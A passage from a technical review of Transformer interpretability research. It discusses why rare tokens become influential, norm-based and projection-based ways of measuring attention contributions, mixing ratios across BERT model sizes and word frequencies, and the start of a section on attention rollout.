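Voita and colleagues based this explanation on the MLM model, in which rare tokens were not the most influential in the lower layers. They suggested that the masked and randomly replaced tokens in MLM training teach the model not to rely too heavily on rare tokens before it has processed their context. To test this, they trained new MT and LM models, giving each input token a 10% chance of being replaced with a random one, and the extreme influence of rare tokens disappeared. They concluded that overfitting probably caused both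 this influence and the rare-word head.

The experiment shows that the extreme influence depends on how a Transformer is trained. It doesn't establish that overfitting was the cause, because random replacement also makes rare tokens less reliable. Suppose the replacements were drawn evenly from the vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. A million tokens of text would then contain 100,000 replacements, or about three for each token in the vocabulary. For "the", which normally occurs some 60,000 times per million, three false occurrences make almost no difference. But a token that normally occurs three times per million would keep 2.7 genuine occurrences and gain 3.1 false ones, so more than half of its occurrences would be errors.

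A model trained on such text should learn to rely less on rare tokens, even if relying on them was a good strategy for clean text. We would therefore expect the extreme influence to disappear under either explanation. The test also used much more random replacement than standard MLM training, which replaces only 1.5% of tokens with random ones and masks another 12%. So it doesn't show which part of MLM training reduces the influence of rare tokens.

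If heavy reliance on rare tokens reflects overfitting, models without it should translate or predict new sentences better. Voita and colleagues don't report this direct test for the models they trained with random replacement. They also don't say whether those models still had a rare-word head, or whether rare tokens remained somewhat more influential than frequent ones after the extreme reliance on them had gone.

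Two other observations count against a simple overfitting explanation. Overfitting normally weakens as training data grows, yet Voita and colleagues report that their findings held for every dataset size, from 2.5 million to 38 million sentence pairs. They don't say whether the extreme influence became smaller with more data. The multilingual model of Zhang and colleagues also had a rare-word head, even though its error on unseen sentences kept falling throughout training. The model therefore showed no overall sign of overfitting, but it could still have relied too much on particular rare words.

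Research on memorisation gives the overfitting explanation some support. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) examined how GPT-Neo 125M, a small left-to-right language model, reproduces passages from its training text. The researchers ranked the tokens in each passage by frequency and measured how much attention each head placed on them when the model began its continuation. The head whose attention was most strongly linked to rare tokens was in layer 1, in a part of the model that is important for memorising passages. The researchers suggest that the model may combine a passage's rare words into a signature and use it to recall the rest of the passage. However, the link between attention and rarity is a correlation, and the same head may also help with unfamiliar text.

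### Translation without learned attention

If the rare-word head is essential to translation, an encoder that can't form one should perform worse. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, trained such encoders for a different purpose, to test whether encoder attention needs to be learned at all. In each encoder layer, they replaced seven of the eight heads with fixed patterns based only on position. One head always attended to the current token, one to the previous token and one to the next. The other four covered the earlier context, the later context, the whole sentence with more weight towards its start, and the whole sentence with more weight towards its end. In another version, they also fixed the eighth head to always attend to the last token.

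The table gives BLEU scores for models with six encoder and six decoder layers. The German models were trained on 2.9 million sentence pairs and the Vietnamese models on 133,000.

| Encoder heads in each layer | English to German | German to English | English to Vietnamese | Vietnamese to English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 learned | 25.02 | 30.99 | 29.85 | 26.15 |
| 7 fixed, 1 learned | 24.63 | 30.61 | 31.05 | 29.16 |
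| 8 fixed | 24.64 | 30.56 | 31.45 | 28.97 |

With all eight heads fixed, the attention weights are the same for any two sentences of equal length, so no head can give a token more weight because it is rare. The German models lost about 0.4 points and the Vietnamese models gained between 1.6 and 2.8, so a rare-word head is not necessary for good translation, at least when the decoder is deep. The Vietnamese models had little training data, and their gains fit the idea that learned attention can overfit. But the gains can't be attributed to the missing rare-word head in particular, because the fixed patterns also removed every other kind of learned attention.

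The models did use a learned head when they had one. Disabling it after training lowered scores by 0.58 points for English to German and 0.78 for German to English. With a decoder of only one layer, the drops were 2.22 and 4.05 points. A model can therefore depend on a head that would have been unnecessary if the model had been trained without it. The same may be true of the rare-word head, so its high relevance in the first layer doesn't mean that the head was necessary.

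Raganato and colleagues also tested whether the German–English models could choose the right translation of an ambiguous word. With one learned head per layer and six decoder layers, the model preferred the correct translation 83.4% of the time on one test and 77.2% on another. Disabling the learned head lowered these figures to 81.6% and 75.7%. The researchers conclude that the head specialises in extracting meaning. They did not establish that it attended to rare words, but uncommon words such as "sonata" often settle which sense of a word is intended. Even with fixed attention, a rare token with a large value vector could affect its neighbours more than "the" does from the same position.

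## How can a layer's output be divided among the tokens it came from?

The PWCCA distance gives one number for a whole group of tokens, and it includes changes unrelated to context. A more direct method uses the fact that attention's output for each token is a sum of vectors. Researchers can trace each vector to the token it came from and compare the vectors' sizes, which gives a separate measurement for every token at every layer.

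### Why attention weights mislead

Many early studies treated the attention weight as the amount that one token takes from another. But a head multiplies each weight by a vector, and a large weight on a very short vector passes on little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, made this explicit by writing the output of one head as

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

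Here $f(x_j)$ is the transformed vector of token $j$ (its value after the output projection), and $b_V$ is a constant vector that BERT adds to every value. In the norm-based analysis, the contribution of token $j$ is $\lVert \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j) \rVert$, the length (norm) of the weighted vector.

They applied this to BERT-base, the standard BERT model, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Within a head, the lengths of the transformed vectors typically vary by about 22% around their mean, so the correction is modest for many tokens, but it is large for the separator token that marks the end of each passage in BERT's input. Heads place unusually large weights on this token, but its transformed vector is short, and tends to be shortest where the weight is largest (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words, weight and length are almost unrelated (−0.06). Clark and colleagues had suggested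 in 2019 that heads attend to the separator when there is no useful information to collect from other tokens, and the short vectors support this.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains that a head's output can't be longer than the weighted average of the lengths of its value vectors. If 90% of the weight falls on a vector of length 0.1 and the rest on vectors of length 1, the output has a length of at most 0.19. Because the head adds so little, the residual connection passes the token on almost unchanged.

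Translation can be used to test weights and norms against known word alignments. Kobayashi and colleagues trained German-to-English models and paired each English word with the German word that had the largest weight, or the largest norm, in the decoder's attention to the source sentence. Measured against reference alignments, the pairs from the best layer had an error rate of 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with norms. GIZA++, a program built for aligning words, had an error rate of 21.0%. Weights did worse mainly because some special tokens, such as the one that ends the sentence, had large weights but short vectors.

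The researchers raise the same objection to derivatives. The derivative of $\alpha f(x)$ with respect to $f(x)$ is just $\alpha$, so it measures how sensitive the output is to a change in the vector but not how much the vector contributes.

### An exact split of the attention block

In 2021, Kobayashi and colleagues extended the analysis from the heads to the residual connection and layer normalisation. The derivation has three steps.

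First, add up what all the heads deliver from token $j$ to token $i$:

$$a_{i,j} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_{i,j}^{(h)}\, f^{(h)}(x_j)$$

Second, add the residual connection. It contributes only the token's own input, so the vector that enters normalisation is

$$y = \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} a_{i,j}}_{\text{context}} + \underbrace{a_{i,i} + x_i}_{\text{the token itself}}$$

Third, divide the normalisation. Write $m(y)$ and $s(y)$ for the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in $y$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for the learned scale and shift. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and the division and the scaling act on every part alike. So it's possible to normalise each part $z$ separately with

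$$g(z) = \frac{z - m(z)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma$$

where $\odot$ means number-by-number multiplication. The parts then add up to the block's output:

$$\tilde{x}_i = g\Big(\sum_{j \neq i} a_{i,j}\Big) + g\left(a_{i,i} + x_i\right) + \beta$$

The shift $\beta$ is the same for every token in every text, so it belongs to neither side. If $\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow \text{context}}$ is the first term and $\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow i}$ the second, the mixing ratio is

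$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow \text{context}} \rVert}{\lVert \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow \text{context}} \rVert + \lVert \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow i} \rVert}$$

This ratio measures how much influence a token receives from other tokens. A ratio of 0 means the block added nothing from other tokens, and a ratio of 0.5 means the part from other tokens is as long as the part from the token itself.

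The split is exact, but it takes the attention weights as given. If "Ibsen" has a key that draws weight away from "letter", the split shows a smaller contribution from "letter" but doesn't attribute the change to "Ibsen". The constant $b_V$ causes a smaller problem. A head's weights add up to 1, so this constant adds the same vector to the output wherever the head attends. But the 2021 formula divides that vector among the tokens by weight, so most of it counts as context.

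### A worked example

Suppose a text has two tokens and the model has one head. The first token's attention weights are 0.1 on itself and 0.9 on its neighbour. The transformed vectors are (1, 0) for the first token and (0, 0.5) for the neighbour, and the first token's input is (3, 0). If we ignore normalisation, we can calculate the context's share of the first token's output in four ways.

- By weights alone, it is 0.9, or 90%.
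- By norms, the neighbour contributes 0.9 × (0, 0.5) = (0, 0.45) and the token contributes 0.1 × (1, 0) = (0.1, 0). The share is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.1), or 82%.
- Attention rollout, a method for combining layers, assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. This halves the share by weights to 45%.
- With the actual residual, the token's own part is (0.1, 0) + (3, 0) = (3.1, 0). The share is 0.45 / (0.45 + 3.1), or 13%.

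The same token thus draws either nearly all or about an eighth of its new representation from its neighbour, depending on what the calculation includes. The share drops similarly in real models. The table gives the average shares that Kobayashi and colleagues found for BERT-base and for RoBERTa-base, a model of the same size with a revised training procedure.

| What the calculation includes | Example | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
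| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weights | 90% | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Norms of the heads' output | 82% | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights, with an equal residual assumed | 45% | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Norms, with the residual measured | 13% | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, with normalisation | – | 18.8% | 16.2% |

These averages come from 992 Wikipedia extracts averaging 122 tokens each. A token that spread its attention evenly over 122 tokens would place 99% of the weight on the others, so the 97.1% mostly reflects how many other tokens there are. In film-review sentences, which average 25 tokens, the share by weights falls to 92.5%. The full mixing ratio barely depends on length, at 18.5% for the film reviews and 18.8% for Wikipedia. It also changes little between training runs, averaging 17.5% with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points across 25 BERT-base models with different random starting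 parameters.

### Layers, masked tokens and model size

The averages hide a wide range. In BERT-base, the lowest mixing ratio for any token in any layer was 1.3% and the highest 61.3%.

Earlier layers tend to mix in more context than later ones. The rank correlation between depth and mixing ratio is −0.67 in BERT-base and −0.98 in RoBERTa-base. Masked tokens are an exception in BERT-base, where their ratio rises to 19–30% in the middle and later layers, compared with an average of 15–20% for all tokens. This makes sense because a masked token, unlike an ordinary one, starts with no information about its word and has to get it from the context. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that most tokens in BERT's input are unmasked and fit their context, so the model can do well by keeping them much as they are.

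The ratio also tends to fall as BERT models get larger.

| Model | Layers | Numbers per token | Mean mixing ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 128 | 37% |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 256 | 26% |
| BERT-small | 4 | 512 | 27% |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 512 | 19% |
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 19% |
| BERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 15% |

The number of layers seems to matter more than the length of the vectors, since BERT-mini and BERT-small have nearly the same ratio. A model with two layers can bring in context only twice, so each layer may have to bring in more of it. A low ratio per layer therefore doesn't mean that the final representation contains little context. RoBERTa doesn't follow the trend, since its 24-layer version has a ratio of 19.7%, higher than the 16.2% of its 12-layer version.

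The low ratios help explain why researchers could remove most attention heads from translation models with little loss. If context contributes little to each block's output, removing some of that contribution changes the representations less than the attention weights would suggest. Kobayashi and colleagues make this connection, but they measured only masked language models, so it remains an inference for translation encoders.

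### Why the context's share is small

The residual connection adds the token's input unchanged. If the vectors from attention were the same size as that input, the context's share would be close to 50%. In BERT-base it is 22.3% before normalisation, which makes the context's part on average only about 0.3 times as long as the token's own, so attention must shrink the vectors it passes on.

One cause is the matrices that produce the transformed vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues estimated how much these lengthen or shorten a random vector of $d$ numbers. They combined the heads of a layer into one transformation, which assumes that all heads place the same weights, and used its singular values $\sigma_k$, the factors by which it stretches vectors along $d$ perpendicular directions:

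$$\text{expansion rate} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \sigma_k^2}$$

The average expansion rate was 0.80 in BERT-large, 0.88 in BERT-base and 1.86 in BERT-tiny, the same order as their mixing ratios. But the shortening of vectors can't be the main cause of low mixing ratios. Shortening the context's part by 12%, as in BERT-base, would lower its share only from 50% to 47%. RoBERTa-base also has a lower mixing ratio than BERT-base, even though its matrices lengthen vectors, with an expansion rate of 1.30.

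The heads' tendency to place large weights on short vectors has a larger effect, because much of the weight then adds almost nothing to the output. Averaging probably contributes too. If a head averages 100 vectors of equal length that point in unrelated directions, the result is only about a tenth as long as each of them. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) found that the transformed vectors in the first layers point in nearly unrelated directions.

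Normalisation then lowers the share further, from 22.3% to 18.8% in BERT-base. The learned scale $\gamma$ can do this by shrinking the positions in the vector where attention contributes most. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the share, because it scales both parts by the same factor. The effect depends on the model, and in RoBERTa-large normalisation changed the average share by only 0.1 percentage points.

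Most current language models normalise before attention, so this last step doesn't come between the sum and the next block. The split still works, and *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) derives it for left-to-right models such as Llama and Qwen.

### What the feed-forward block changes

The mixing ratio covers only the attention block. The feed-forward block that follows can strengthen some parts of the mixed vector it receives and weaken others. *GlobEnc* (2022) extended the norm-based method to the normalisation after this block but left out the feed-forward network because the network's activation function is not linear. Applying the function to a sum gives a different result from applying it to each part and adding the results.

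Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, solved this with integrated gradients, a technique that increases the input steadily from zero to its actual value and adds up each part's effect along the way. For a single neuron with activation function $g$, where $g(0) = 0$, the result is simple. If the neuron receives the parts $z_1, \dots, z_n$ with a total of $S$, then the share of part $j$ is

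$$z_j \int_0^1 g'(tS)\,dt = z_j\,\frac{g(S)}{S}$$

Every part is multiplied by the same factor, and the shares add up exactly to the neuron's output. For a function that sets negative numbers to zero, the factor is 1 when the total is positive and 0 when it is negative.

Suppose two such neurons receive (−3, 1) from the token itself and (1, 2) from its context. These vectors have lengths of 3.16 and 2.24, so the context's share is 41%. The first neuron's total is −2, so it outputs zero. The second neuron's total is 3, so it passes on 1 from the token and 2 from the context. The context's share rises to 67%, although no information has been added from other positions.

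The team applied the method to 11 masked language models and to small versions of two left-to-right models, GPT-2 and OPT. They ranked all pairs of tokens in a text by contribution before and after each component. They measured the change as one minus the correlation between the two rankings. For the feed-forward network, this change averaged 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. In BERT, the largest changes were in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11. Many of the pairs that the network strengthened most were pieces of one word or words in a fixed expression, such as "rather" and "than". The strengthening correlated only weakly, between 0.06 and 0.14, with how often the two tokens occur together in Wikipedia.

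The next two steps undid much of the change. In most layers, the vector that the residual connection carried past the feed-forward network was more than twice as long as the network's output. The normalisation that followed shrank the few positions in the vector where the network's output was unusually large. These positions accounted for most of the effect. Ignoring the 1% of positions with the smallest scale $\gamma$ lowered the network's score from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT-base and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2.

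This suggests that measuring only the attention block is a reasonable simplification, at least in models of this kind. However, the score compares how token pairs rank, so the context's total share could rise or fall without affecting the score if every pair changed by a similar factor.

### Do norms miss the direction of the vectors?

The main objection to norm-based analysis is that a vector's length doesn't determine its effect on a sum. Two vectors with large norms cancel out if they point in opposite directions. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà add that a few positions in Transformer vectors have disproportionately large values, which can dominate the norm because it squares every number.

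They proposed measuring how close each token's part is to the block's full output. Using the Manhattan length (the sum of absolute values, written $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$), the contribution of token $j$ is

$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \lVert \tilde{x}_i \rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{x}_i - \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow j} \rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \lVert \tilde{x}_i \rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{x}_i - \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow k} \rVert_1\right)}$$

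Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, instead use projection, which measures how far each part reaches in the direction of the total. If a total $o$ is the sum of parts $p_j$, the share of part $j$ is

$$c_j = \frac{\langle o,\, p_j \rangle}{\lVert o \rVert^2}$$

where the angle brackets denote the dot product. These shares add up to 1, and a part that opposes the total has a negative share. Cunningham and Cirone apply the formula to the output of attention without the residual connection, but it works for any sum.

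The worked example can be repeated with the context's part pointing in three different directions in turn, while its length stays at 0.45 and the token's own part stays at (3.1, 0).

| Context's part | Share by norms | Share by distance | Share by projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.45, 0), same direction | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| (0, 0.45), right angle | 13% | 13% | 2% |
| (−0.45, 0), opposite direction | 13% | 0% | −17% |

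Both alternatives did better than norms in tests where tokens were removed. Ferrando and colleagues deleted the tokens each method ranked as most important and measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell. A larger fall means the model relied more on the deleted tokens. For BERT on film-review sentences, the fall was 0.30 with distances and 0.13 with norms, using the ordinary length for both. Distances also did better in all the other comparisons, which covered three models and four datasets.

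Cunningham and Cirone ran a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They set the value vectors of selected tokens to zero and measured how much worse the models predicted the text. Attention weights were the least reliable guide to which tokens mattered. Multiplying them by the norm helped, and accounting for direction brought the largest further improvement.

These results are good evidence against using norms to rank individual tokens. They are weaker evidence against the mixing ratio, which adds up the context tokens' contributions before taking the norm and so accounts for any cancellation between them. The ratio misses only the angle between that sum and the token's own contribution. Also, the removal tests measure which tokens matter for a prediction, whereas the mixing ratio measures how much of a representation came from other tokens.

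For that purpose, projection has its own weakness. BERT normalises the sum, which removes differences in overall length. In the example, a context vector that points in the same direction as the token's own part therefore does not affect the result, yet projection gives it a share of 13%. Of the three vectors, only the one at a right angle changes the result, turning the output by about 8 degrees, but its share is just 2%. Neither number is the correct amount of context, because "how much" can mean the size of what arrives or the size of the change it makes.

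A short value vector that receives a lot of weight can still affect the output through its direction. In many left-to-right models, the first token is an attention sink, which means it receives a lot of attention weight but has a short value vector. Cunningham and Cirone found that in Llama-3.1-8B this vector points slightly away from the other tokens' value vectors, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while those vectors point slightly towards one another, with an average of about 0.2. When they shortened the sink's vector towards zero, the model's predictions steadily got worse. They conclude that the sink cancels the small, unwanted contributions that add up when a head places a little weight on many tokens. A norm-based measure shows that the sink's contribution is small, but not that it cancels part of the other tokens' contributions.

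*DecompX* (2023) carries the separate vectors through the whole model instead of reducing them to lengths at every layer. Only at the end does it convert each vector into a positive or negative contribution to the score of a possible answer. *DePass* (2025) does much the same, and can also measure the vectors along a chosen direction at any layer. Both methods preserve signs and cancellations from layer to layer, but their results depend on which answer or direction the researcher chooses.

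## Do frequent words take in more context in masked language models?

In BERT-base and BERT-large, frequent words take in more context than rare ones when the calculation includes more than attention weights. In smaller BERT models, this difference disappears or reverses (Kobayashi et al., 2021). Frequent words in BERT-base also have shorter vectors to pass on to other tokens (Kobayashi et al., 2020). Kobayashi and colleagues described both results as BERT "discounting" frequent words, but the 2020 result is about what a word sends to other tokens, not how much context it takes in.

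### What frequent words send

In the 2020 study, Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia extracts through BERT-base. For each token, they recorded the average attention weight it received and the length of its transformed vector. They averaged both over all 144 heads and compared them with the token's frequency rank in a reconstruction of BERT's training data.

Frequency rank had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with vector length and only 0.06 with attention weight. Spearman's correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities put the tokens in the same order. Rank numbers rise as words get rarer, so rarer words tend to have longer vectors.

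Special tokens and punctuation complicate this result. In BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 items, the full stop ranks second by frequency, the comma third, the separator 28th, and the token that opens every input 50th. All four receive large attention weights, which tend to be largest where their vectors are shortest. When the researchers left these four out, the correlation with vector length fell slightly to 0.69, while the correlation with attention weight rose to 0.28. They concluded that BERT reduces the information from frequent words by adjusting vector length and not attention weight. This conclusion is too strong for ordinary words, because the rarer ones have longer vectors and also receive somewhat more attention.

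The rank correlation is strong, but the lengths within a head vary only modestly. The result also averages over all 12 layers, so it can't be used to test the exception that Voita and colleagues found in the lower layers of their masked language model, where rare tokens were not the most influential.

### What frequent words receive

Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much context a token takes in with the mixing ratio, which is the context's share of an attention block's output. They calculated it in five ways for BERT-base on the same Wikipedia extracts and correlated each version with frequency rank. A negative correlation means that more frequent words take in more context.

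| What the calculation includes | Correlation with frequency rank | Which words take in more context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weights | 0.16 | Rare words, slightly |
| Norms of the heads' output | −0.39 | Frequent words |
| Weights, with an equal residual assumed | 0.16 | Rare words, slightly |
| Norms, with the residual measured | −0.84 | Frequent words |
| The same, with normalisation | −0.54 | Frequent words |

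A study based on attention weights would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion. Assuming that the residual connection contributes as much as attention doesn't change this, because it halves every token's share and leaves their order unchanged.

The separator receives large attention weights but has a short vector, which may explain part of the reversal. If rare words attend more to the separator, they would place more weight on other tokens but take in less from them. The paper doesn't report how attention to the separator varies with word frequency.

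The short vectors of frequent words also affect the calculation based on the heads' output alone. Suppose a frequent word and a rare word both have a weight of 0.1 on themselves and receive a context vector of length 0.45. If their own transformed vectors have lengths of 0.5 and 1, the context's share is 90% for the frequent word and 82% for the rare one. Adding a residual of length 3 in the same direction as the word's own part reduces the shares to 12.9% and 12.7%. Short vectors could therefore account for some of the −0.39, but probably for little of the −0.84.

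With the residual included, the ratio mostly reflects the length of the context's part. The vectors entering BERT-base's layers typically vary in length by only about 12%, so the token's own part is similar in length for most tokens. The correlation of −0.84 is therefore good evidence that attention produces longer context vectors for frequent words.

Normalisation weakens the correlation to −0.54, possibly because its learned scale shrinks or stretches the few dimensions that hold unusually large values. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links these values in BERT and RoBERTa to how often a token occurs in the training data. These dimensions could therefore account for part of the relation between mixing ratio and frequency. Recalculating the ratio without them would test this.

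The result holds for other kinds of text. On film reviews, news and a collection of ten genres, the correlations with the residual range from −0.77 to −0.81, and those with normalisation from −0.40 to −0.42. The correlations with normalisation are weaker than on Wikipedia mainly because short texts contain a larger proportion of special tokens. Without the opening and separator tokens, they range from −0.50 to −0.57, compared with −0.58 on Wikipedia.

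The random starting parameters matter more. Across 25 BERT-base models trained from different starting parameters, the correlation with the residual averaged −0.79 (standard deviation 0.02). With normalisation, it averaged −0.36 (standard deviation 0.10). The widely used BERT-base has a correlation of −0.54 with normalisation, which is stronger than that average.

### Smaller models show no relation or the opposite

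This was the only main finding in the 2021 paper that did not hold across model sizes. The table gives the correlations with frequency rank for all six BERT models.

| Model | Layers | Attention weights | Norms, with the residual | The same, with normalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | 24 | 0.44 | −0.83 | −0.71 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 0.16 | −0.84 | −0.54 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | −0.09 | −0.41 | −0.02 |
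| BERT-small | 4 | −0.05 | −0.22 | 0.19 |
| BERT-mini | 4 | −0.52 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| BERT-tiny | 2 | −0.75 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

For the models at both ends of the table, the attention weight on other tokens and the full mixing ratio vary with word frequency in opposite directions. In BERT-tiny, frequent words place more of their attention on other tokens, but rare words have the higher mixing ratio. In BERT-large, both patterns are reversed.

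The differences between sizes are probably too large to come from random starting parameters alone. BERT-large and BERT-medium both lie more than three standard deviations from the average of the 25 BERT-base models, in opposite directions. However, the comparison includes only one model of each of the other sizes, and smaller models might vary more.

Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to treat frequent words this way when it has enough representational power. They note that the larger BERT models also perform better on language tasks. Two comparisons in the table suggest that both depth and width matter. BERT-medium and BERT-small have vectors of the same length and the same number of heads, but BERT-medium has twice as many layers and a more negative correlation. BERT-small and BERT-mini have the same number of layers, but BERT-small has vectors twice as long and twice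 as many heads, and its correlation is also more negative.

This doesn't show that the pattern makes a model better. Larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways, any of which could improve performance. The 25 BERT-base models would allow a better test, because they have the same capacity but different correlations. If the pattern is useful, the models with the strongest correlations should tend to perform best. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

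Depth alone could also explain the pattern, even if extra capacity doesn't contribute. In a deeper model, unlike a two-layer one, the representations of rare words can stay almost unchanged through many layers while those of frequent words continue to take in context. Correlations for individual layers would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper gives only one correlation per model and method.

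The researchers left RoBERTa out of the frequency analysis because they would have had to reconstruct its training data to count the words.

### A comparison with older text methods

Kobayashi and colleagues call the pattern a desirable property because older methods for representing texts also reduce the role of common words. In 1958, Hans Peter Luhn proposed a way to summarise articles automatically by selecting the sentences richest in significant words, which excluded the most common words of the language. A more recent method, smooth inverse frequency (SIF), represents a sentence by a weighted average of its word vectors. A word $w$ that makes up a share $p(w)$ of all running text gets the weight

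$$\frac{a}{a + p(w)}$$

where $a$ is a small constant. With $a = 0.001$, a word that makes up 7% of a text, as "the" does in the Brown Corpus, gets a weight of 0.014. A word that occurs once in a million gets 0.999.

SIF is closer to the 2020 finding than to the 2021 one because it reduces what a common word contributes to a sum, much as BERT's attention does by using shorter vectors for frequent words. A high mixing ratio at "the" means that the representation there contains less of "the" and more of its context, but that representation would still count as much as any other in a plain average over the sentence.

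The researchers use this difference to explain why averaging BERT's representations gives poor sentence vectors. In older word embeddings such as word2vec, important words tend to have longer vectors, so a sum gives them more weight. BERT's layer normalisation keeps vector lengths similar, and the researchers suggest that BERT encodes a word's importance in the mixing ratio instead. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by building sentence vectors.

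In *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) found that contrastive fine-tuning increased the emphasis that BERT-style sentence encoders place on informative words. This fine-tuning trains a model to give related sentences similar vectors and unrelated sentences different ones. One of their two measures of informativeness was self-information, which is higher for rarer words. They estimated how much each word contributed to the sentence vector, so their result supports the comparison with SIF but does not show that frequent words take in more context.

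### Why did rare tokens change more in the 2019 model?

The BERT-base result seems to conflict with what Voita and colleagues found in their masked language model. In that model, rare tokens changed more than frequent ones in the layers near the top, where the model was restoring token identity. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

Model size alone may explain the conflict. The 2019 model had six layers and 512 numbers per token, which puts it between BERT-small and BERT-medium. With normalisation included, those models have correlations of 0.19 and −0.02, so there is little reason to expect frequent words to take in more context in a model of that size. The 2019 result conflicts mainly with the results for BERT-base and BERT-large, which are much larger.

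Another difference is that the PWCCA distance includes the feed-forward block and the mixing ratio doesn't. A rare token could take in little context and still change a lot when the feed-forward block turns a general representation back into one for a specific word. In BERT-base, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) measured large feed-forward effects in layers 9 to 11, and the residual connection cancelled less of them than usual in layers 10 and 11. These layers are near the top of the 12-layer model, where we would expect it to restore token identity. The researchers didn't break these effects down by word frequency, so their results don't show whether rare words change more in these layers.

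Masking could also affect the results. The 2021 study masked about 12% of the tokens in its test text and kept them in the frequency correlations even when it excluded other special tokens. The masked tokens had unusually high mixing ratios, but the paper doesn't state which frequency rank it gave them, so leaving them out could strengthen or weaken the result. Voita and colleagues used unmasked text in one test and masked text in another, but they don't specify which they used to compare change with frequency. If they masked some tokens and grouped them by the original word, the rare group would have included positions where the model had to recover a rare word from context alone, which could require large changes near the top of the model.

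Finally, the 2019 result concerns particular layers, while the 2021 correlations summarise a whole model, so frequent words could take in more context overall even if rare words took in more in the last few layers. The mix of words in each frequency group could also have affected the PWCCA distances.

Model size and the feed-forward block seem the most likely explanations, because measurements indicate that both make a difference. Applying the two methods to one model, layer by layer and on unmasked text, would show how much of the conflict remains.

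### Newer masked models

Two studies from 2026 examined representations after whole layers, including the feed-forward block, and their results mostly agree with the 2021 finding. Cho and colleagues placed 800 words in the same 128 sentence templates and measured how much each word's representation varied between sentences. Words that carried less information of their own generally varied more. This held in most layers of most of the ten models, which included BERT-base and the multilingual masked language model XLM-RoBERTa-large. They compared each word only with itself, so the result can't come from the number of different words in a group.

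Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues tested whether function words pick up the topic of a document (*The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, 2026). They ran two masked language models, ModernBERT and BigBird-RoBERTa-large, on 928 medical abstracts from 15 specialties. They averaged the representations of each abstract's determiners, pronouns and prepositions, then trained a simple classifier to identify the specialty from this average. They did the same with nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

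The classifier identified the specialty well from the content words, even at the earliest layers. It was much less accurate with the function words at first, but improved sharply around layer 19 and ended up nearly as accurate. A word such as "the" gives almost no information about whether an abstract concerns cardiology or neurology, so its representation must have acquired that information from other words. This is direct evidence that function words take in context, but it doesn't show that they take in more than content words do. Content words indicate the topic from the start, so the classifier's accuracy doesn't show how much more topic information they gained from context. Averaging over many function words could also make the topic easy to detect even if each word's representation contains little information about it.

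In the same paper, Vallisa and colleagues also recorded which tokens in a document had the most similar representations at each layer, and these results give a different impression. In the two masked models, the neighbours of function words changed relatively little from the first layer. A function word can therefore take in the topic of a document and still stay close to much the same tokens, especially if those tokens take in the topic too.

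## How is influence measured over many layers?

The mixing ratio describes a single attention block, but a token passes through a dozen or more blocks, and the influence of other tokens accumulates. Suppose a left-to-right model reads "Ibsen burned", and in every layer "burned" takes 30% of its new representation from "Ibsen". After one layer, 70% of the representation still comes from "burned" itself. After two, 70% of that 70% remains, or 49%, and 51% comes from "Ibsen". After twelve, about 99% comes from "Ibsen".

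The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of total mixing in BERT. BERT-base has an average mixing ratio of 18.8%, so a token keeps 81.2% of its representation in each of 12 layers, and about 8% of its final representation has stayed at its own position throughout. This falls to 2% for BERT-large (24 layers at 15%) and rises to 40% for BERT-tiny (two layers at 37%). BERT-large therefore mixes least in each layer but most overall. These estimates treat the mixing ratio as the share of a representation that comes from other tokens, use averages, and ignore information that leaves a position and later returns.

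More careful methods multiply the shares of individual tokens, remove a token and measure what changes, or take derivatives through the whole network.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, turned this arithmetic into a method called attention rollout. For each layer $l$, it averages the attention weights of all heads into one table $A^{(l)}$ and gives the residual connection half of the total. It then multiplies the tables of all $L$ layers:

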